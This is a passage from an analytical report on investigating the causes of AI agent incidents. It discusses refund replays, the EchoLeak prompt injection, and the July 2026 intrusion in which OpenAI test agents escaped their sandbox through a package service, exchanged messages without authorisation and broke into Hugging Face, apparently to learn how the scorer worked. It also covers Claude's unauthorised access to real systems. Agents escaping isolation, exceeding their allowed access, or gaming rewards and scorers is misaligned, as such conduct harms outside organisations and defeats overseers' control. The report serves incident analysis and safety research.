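The shop can go further if it controls the random choices. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software uses a random number to pick one. Suppose the shop runs its replays in pairs, using the same sequence of random numbers with the new index and with the old:

| | Refused with old index | Paid with old index | Total |
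|---|---|---|---|
| Refused with new index | 116 | 4 | 120 |
| Paid with new index | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

When the replays were independent, the shop couldn't fill in the cells inside the table. Now it can see that 24 of the 80 wrong refunds disappear with the old index, which gives a probability of causation of 0.3 instead of a range from 0.25 to 1. The new index also prevented 4 wrong refunds, so the assumption that it never prevents one is false for this conversation. If the log contains the random numbers from the actual conversation, the shop can rerun that conversation once with the old index and get a single answer.

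This precision depends on the assumption that the random numbers would have been the same with the old index. Dawid said that deciding what two worlds share takes imagination, and this assumption is that kind of decision. In Pearl's terms, the numbers are background facts that stay the same when the investigator changes the index. Recording them provides their actual, exact values, but the investigator still has to decide to hold them fixed.

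The result also depends on how the software turns random numbers into choices. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 decides whether a refund is paid. One program pays if the number is below 0.4 with the new index and below 0.3 with the old one. A quarter of the refunds it pays with the new index would not be paid with the old index and the same number. Another program pays if the number is below 0.4 with the new index and above 0.7 with the old one, so none of its refunds would still be paid. Both programs pay 40% of the time with the new index and 30% with the old, so comparing rates cannot distinguish them.

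The shop can reply that it is asking about the program it actually used. That is reasonable for a single choice, but a conversation involves hundreds. Once the two replies differ by a word, the next random number applies to a different sentence in each, and it is no longer clear what sharing that number means. Shah says shared draws are hard to achieve when the texts diverge and leaves them for later work. A supplier could fairly object to paying for a refund on the basis of one rerun, since that rerun might have ended differently if the software had listed the same words in another order.

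### Misunderstanding or disregard

Replays may also help when investigators know what an agent did but not what kind of error it made. In the EchoLeak case, outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had misunderstood where the attacker's instructions came from or had recognized the source and followed them anyway. Microsoft could have replayed the attack with the email clearly marked as coming from a stranger. If the leaks had stopped, that would have been evidence of a misunderstanding.

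A model's response to a statement can depend heavily on where the statement seems to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues showed models the same wrong claim, presented as the model's own earlier reasoning or as the words of a user, a tool or a stored memory. Changing only the apparent source raised the rate at which the models openly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.

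But a clearer label may act as a warning as well as remove confusion, so an agent that had recognised the stranger's email all along might also stop. If the leaks continued, the agent might still have misunderstood something else, such as which data it was allowed to share. Changing a single condition therefore rarely separates the two explanations.

A better test of the refund case would independently vary how clearly the policy forbids the payment and whether the agent has anything to gain by paying, such as a high satisfaction score from the customer. If the refunds stop when the policy is clear, whether or not the score counts, confusion is the better explanation. If they continue under a clear policy but stop when the score no longer counts, the agent was probably pursuing the score. The replays show only which conditions the agent responds to. Calling the second pattern intent is an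 interpretation, and critics can reject it without disputing the results.

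## An investigation that needed both: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators could not replay the incident as the shop replayed its refund conversation, because OpenAI had cut off access to the model that carried out most of the break-in. They had logs and some counts from training. The timing also helped, because OpenAI happened to have closed the agents' earlier routes to the internet only days before the break-in.

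The intrusion happened while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that the customer versions have. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI writes that an internal research model, which it never intended to release, drove the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with more safeguards, also took part.

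The isolation depended partly on an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. Agents found flaws in this service, reached the internet through it, and began exchanging messages that OpenAI had not meant to allow. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

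OpenAI published its own report and let in outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

### Conditions and evidence

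OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages between agents. Its account of training and its timeline suggest further conditions. The evidence for each is of two kinds:

| Condition | What happened repeatedly | What would have to be true of this case |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents could not solve | 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 22% that no model had ever solved | With solvable tasks, they would not have looked for a way out |
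| Training that rewarded persistence or exploiting the environment | Probing beyond the task became more common during a training run | Without those rewards, the model would have stayed within its limits |
| Access to a shared service | Agents misused the service in May, June and July | Without it, they would not have got out or found one another |
| The 27 June decision not to stop a run | Nothing comparable, as staff made this decision once | Stopping would have prevented the July intrusion |
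| No production safeguards | Attacks on infrastructure fell up to a hundredfold in later tests with some of them | The safeguards would have prevented the intrusion |

The middle column supports general causal claims, and the last column contains singular ones.

Similar conduct in May makes the first and third conditions more credible. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing file of protein data, left a message asking other agents for it. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. Neither of the first two tasks involved hacking, so this kind of behaviour can occur without a security test. But OpenAI found these cases by looking for misconduct, and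 does not report how many agents with missing files gave up.

### The missing rate for solvable tasks

OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks look like a first step toward a risk ratio. If the agents discussed 100 different tasks, 93 came from the 198 that no model had ever solved (47% of that set) and 7 came from the other 700 (1%). An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others, and this ratio is the same however many tasks the agents discussed.

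That ratio is for tasks, though. A risk ratio for agents would compare how often agents with unsolvable tasks joined the attack with how often the others did, and neither report gives the rate for agents with solvable tasks. Wijk and colleagues could not have calculated it from the transcripts they studied, because OpenAI selected those by searching for contact with the message channel or signs of the intrusion, which would leave out an agent that solved its task and stopped. The investigators write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the company withheld some of the exact figures.

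If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, and OpenAI spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 had a task from the unsolved set. Only about 1,200 agents in total joined the exchange of messages, so most agents with unsolved tasks did not. An unsolvable task may have made an agent much more likely to join, but it was not enough by itself.

Sorting the tasks into solvable and impossible ones is also difficult. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's makers that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, yet only 22% of the tasks had no correct answer from any model. If the estimate is right, models must have obtained correct answers to some impossible tasks in some other way. A comparison that counted those tasks as solvable would put the agents assigned to them in the wrong group.

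Run length also complicates the comparison. OpenAI found that agents joined the message channel more often when they had larger reasoning budgets, and an agent with an impossible task naturally runs longer. Comparing only runs of equal length would hide part of the task's effect, because the task influences the length. But OpenAI set the reasoning budgets in advance, so it could compare agents with the same budget on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

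### Rewards and shared access

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found cases in which agents had earned rewards for going beyond their task. In one, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no setting for that. It gained extra privileges on its machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. In one such run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

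These rates include successful and uneventful runs in the denominator. But they compare earlier and later stages of the same training, during which the model was also becoming more capable generally. A more capable model might find more openings even if nobody rewarded it for using them. To separate the effect of the reward from that of general capability, OpenAI would need a similar training run that did not reward such successes.

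The research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. That share is weak evidence that that training made the model more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, for the same reason that the share of unsafe runs in ActBench was weak evidence. OpenAI may have launched far more agents with the research model.

The evidence that shared access mattered comes mostly from the order of events. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that first found working Hugging Face credentials was probably acting on another agent's request. On 11 July, that agent found a first way into Hugging Face's data, and others reproduced it. The share of agents on the channel taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. This sequence is consistent with the agents' messages spreading the attack, but it does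 not show that a lone agent with enough time would have failed. The investigators say more experiments would be needed to know how hard some of the group's achievements were.

One agent's success changed what hundreds of others did, so the 700 agents were not independent failures. In an estimate of how often such an attack develops, the whole group is closer to a single case.

### A cause found only in the transcripts

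None of OpenAI's rates covers one plausible cause of the intrusion, which is what the agents believed about how their answers would be scored. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out a shortcut to the correct answers. The agents did not use it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how answers were obtained.

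If so, the agents' mistake was probably a but-for cause of the attack. Agents that knew about the missing check could have submitted their answers and finished, so telling them would have prevented the break-in, though by making cheating easier.

OpenAI describes the motive differently, as an attempt to find the solutions online. If that was the motive, developers should keep solutions out of reach to prevent similar attacks, but this would have left much of the agents' reason for attacking in place if they wanted to understand the scorer.

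### Would stopping on 27 June have helped?

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

Whether this decision was a but-for cause depends on what the staff would have done instead. Stopping only that run might have changed little. The package service broke down anyway on 4 July under the agents' heavy use, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. The agents that entered Hugging Face's production systems came from experiments that began on 7 July.

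If the people on call that day had stopped all such tests until they understood why the agents were communicating, the July experiments might have started later, with better monitoring, or not at all. This is the more convincing alternative, but it would have required much more of them. OpenAI says that even after the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages. The company says only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

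OpenAI is more definite about its monitoring, claiming that the system it now uses to check models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An outsider could test this claim by running the monitor on the saved transcripts. The test would be easy to pass, however, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident and knew what it had to catch.

An alert also prevents an incident only if someone acts on it. On 27 June staff investigated an alert, but the run continued. OpenAI now expects teams that receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, an alert would probably have led to a pause, so the company's counterfactual is about the monitor and the rule together.

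The largest effect in the report is that of the missing safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from one of its products could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of its former rate. In the formula for the probability of causation, a hundredfold ratio gives a lower bound of 0.99.

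That bound applies to the July intrusion only if the experiments resembled it. OpenAI does not name the models it tested, and it had stopped running the research model by 25 July. "Can fall" may also describe the best result rather than the usual one. Even if the figure holds, it partly reflects the purpose of the test, since OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. For the next test, it would be more useful to keep the models unrestricted and isolate them better.

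### Closing the known routes

OpenAI had already tried to improve the isolation, and the result is the closest thing to an experiment in the incident. On 5 and 6 July it rebuilt the package service, withdrew the shared login from new work and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Work resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's timeline records a successful connection to the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest run in the outside investigators' data. By that afternoon the agents were exchanging messages again.

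The agents escaped on 8 July without using the flaws that OpenAI had closed, so those flaws cannot be but-for causes of the escape. The flaw they used instead may not be one either, because if OpenAI had closed it too, the agents might have found another flaw, a backup cause. They found more unknown flaws in the same service on 9 and 13 July, but by then they had internet access and one another's help. The later discoveries therefore do not prove that the agents could have escaped if the 8 July flaw had been closed.

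The agents exploited a vulnerability in the package service, so in that sense the vulnerability caused the intrusion. But it is a poor choice of root cause, because repairing known vulnerabilities did not prevent a recurrence.

The unplanned test left the other conditions in place. After the repair, OpenAI still had agents with unsolvable tasks, a service that many of them could reach, and too little monitoring. It also had a model trained during the weeks when agents could use that service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Any of these could explain why the repair failed. The size of the July experiments could also explain it, since more agents are more likely to find an opening. Neither report compares the size of those experiments with that of the June runs.

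Internet access was not enough to cause the breach either. Agents had found a way to reach the internet by 26 May, and some used exposed Hugging Face credentials that month, but OpenAI describes no breach of Hugging Face's production systems before July. Something else must have changed, perhaps the number of agents or how well they cooperated.

OpenAI's response from 20 July was much more thorough. Within days, the company stopped ExploitGym, cut the research environment's connections, removed the package service from it and shut down the research model. Because these steps came so close together, the absence of a similar intrusion afterwards would not show which of them was necessary.

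### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in late July and August. At first they had about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 and included, by their estimate, a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message channel. About 7% of the transcripts are unreliable in places. The investigators noticed only small, obvious errors, but could not rule out others that were harder to see.

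Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. No team could read that much in six days, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators caught no deliberate lie, but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

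This weakens some findings more than others. The investigators could check the order of events against records from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Their account of the agents' motives depends more on which passages the AI readers selected and how they summarised them. The claim about the scorer is therefore less certain than the claim about when agents joined the attack.

The agreed scope matters at least as much as the number of days. It covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, how training had produced the conduct, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and whether the conduct belonged to a wider pattern. The outsiders could therefore check much of the record of this case but almost none of the evidence from repeated incidents, so readers have to rely on OpenAI for that evidence. The outsiders also could not run the research model, so they could not test their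 explanations by changing one condition.

### Counting and removing training data

METR had proposed a fuller inquiry in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. The list shows that the problem extends beyond one company but, like other collections of failures, it doesn't show how often they occur.

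METR's first proposal for studying training is to run classifiers (here, language models instructed to label text) over the training data and count similar conduct, which would give evidence about rates. The most useful count would record both whether an agent exploited its environment and whether it earned a reward. If exploiting the environment earned a reward more often than honest attempts at the same tasks, training favoured it. OpenAI has done some counting of this kind, but independent researchers could choose their own definitions and check the labels. They would need to do so because, when a classifier reads a model's reasoning, the count may rise only because the model has become more explicit about what it is doing.

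Counting cannot show how the model would have behaved without those episodes. For even more thorough investigations, METR also recommends removing parts of the training data and studying the effect on behaviour. For example, researchers would train a second model without the episodes that rewarded exploiting the environment, then run the same tests on both models. Suppose the original model broke out of its sandbox in 20 of 1,000 runs and the retrained one in 5. Leaving aside chance variation, the probability that those episodes were a but-for cause of any one of the original model's break-outs would be at least 0.75.

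This is an intervention on training, a suspected cause, and neither the logs nor the July repairs provide one. But the evidence is about models trained and tested in a certain way, so it applies to the intrusion only as far as the tests resemble it. To resemble this incident, the tests would have to run whole groups of agents that can communicate, and each group would count as one observation.

Removing data can also mislead. If the model could have learned the same habit from any of several parts of its training, removing one would change nothing, just as any one of the changes to Grok might have been enough on its own. The retrained model may also break out less often only because it is worse at finding flaws, so researchers would have to check that it still does ordinary tasks as well as before. Two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, so researchers might need to retrain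 more than one. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### The incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search for similar incidents. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems in four incidents during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of runs with internet access that included the fourth. The company discovered the omission while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

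The rate of four incidents in 481 million runs is low partly because most of those runs gave Claude little or no opportunity to reach an outside system. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The relevant rate is the share of runs with that error that ended in an intrusion, because it would show how often Claude behaved safely when it had the same opportunity.

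Claude did not have to break out of anything, so it would almost certainly not have reached those systems without the mistaken internet connection. This counterfactual claim does not depend on a rate across many cases. At OpenAI, cutting the known connections did not contain the agents. Internet access is therefore a much better candidate for the root cause of Anthropic's incidents than of the intrusion at Hugging Face.

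It does not explain why Claude continued despite signs that the systems were real. Anthropic found two recurring problems: Claude tended to disregard or misread such evidence, and it was willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. As with EchoLeak, replaying the tests with a clear statement that the internet connection is real might help separate the two problems, but that alone probably would not establish why Claude continued.

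METR is investigating these incidents under broader terms than it had at OpenAI. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can check for itself whether they recurred. It also allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information.

METR has published two other studies of Anthropic since then, but neither includes this inquiry's findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the Risk Report. A longer study in November covered how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*
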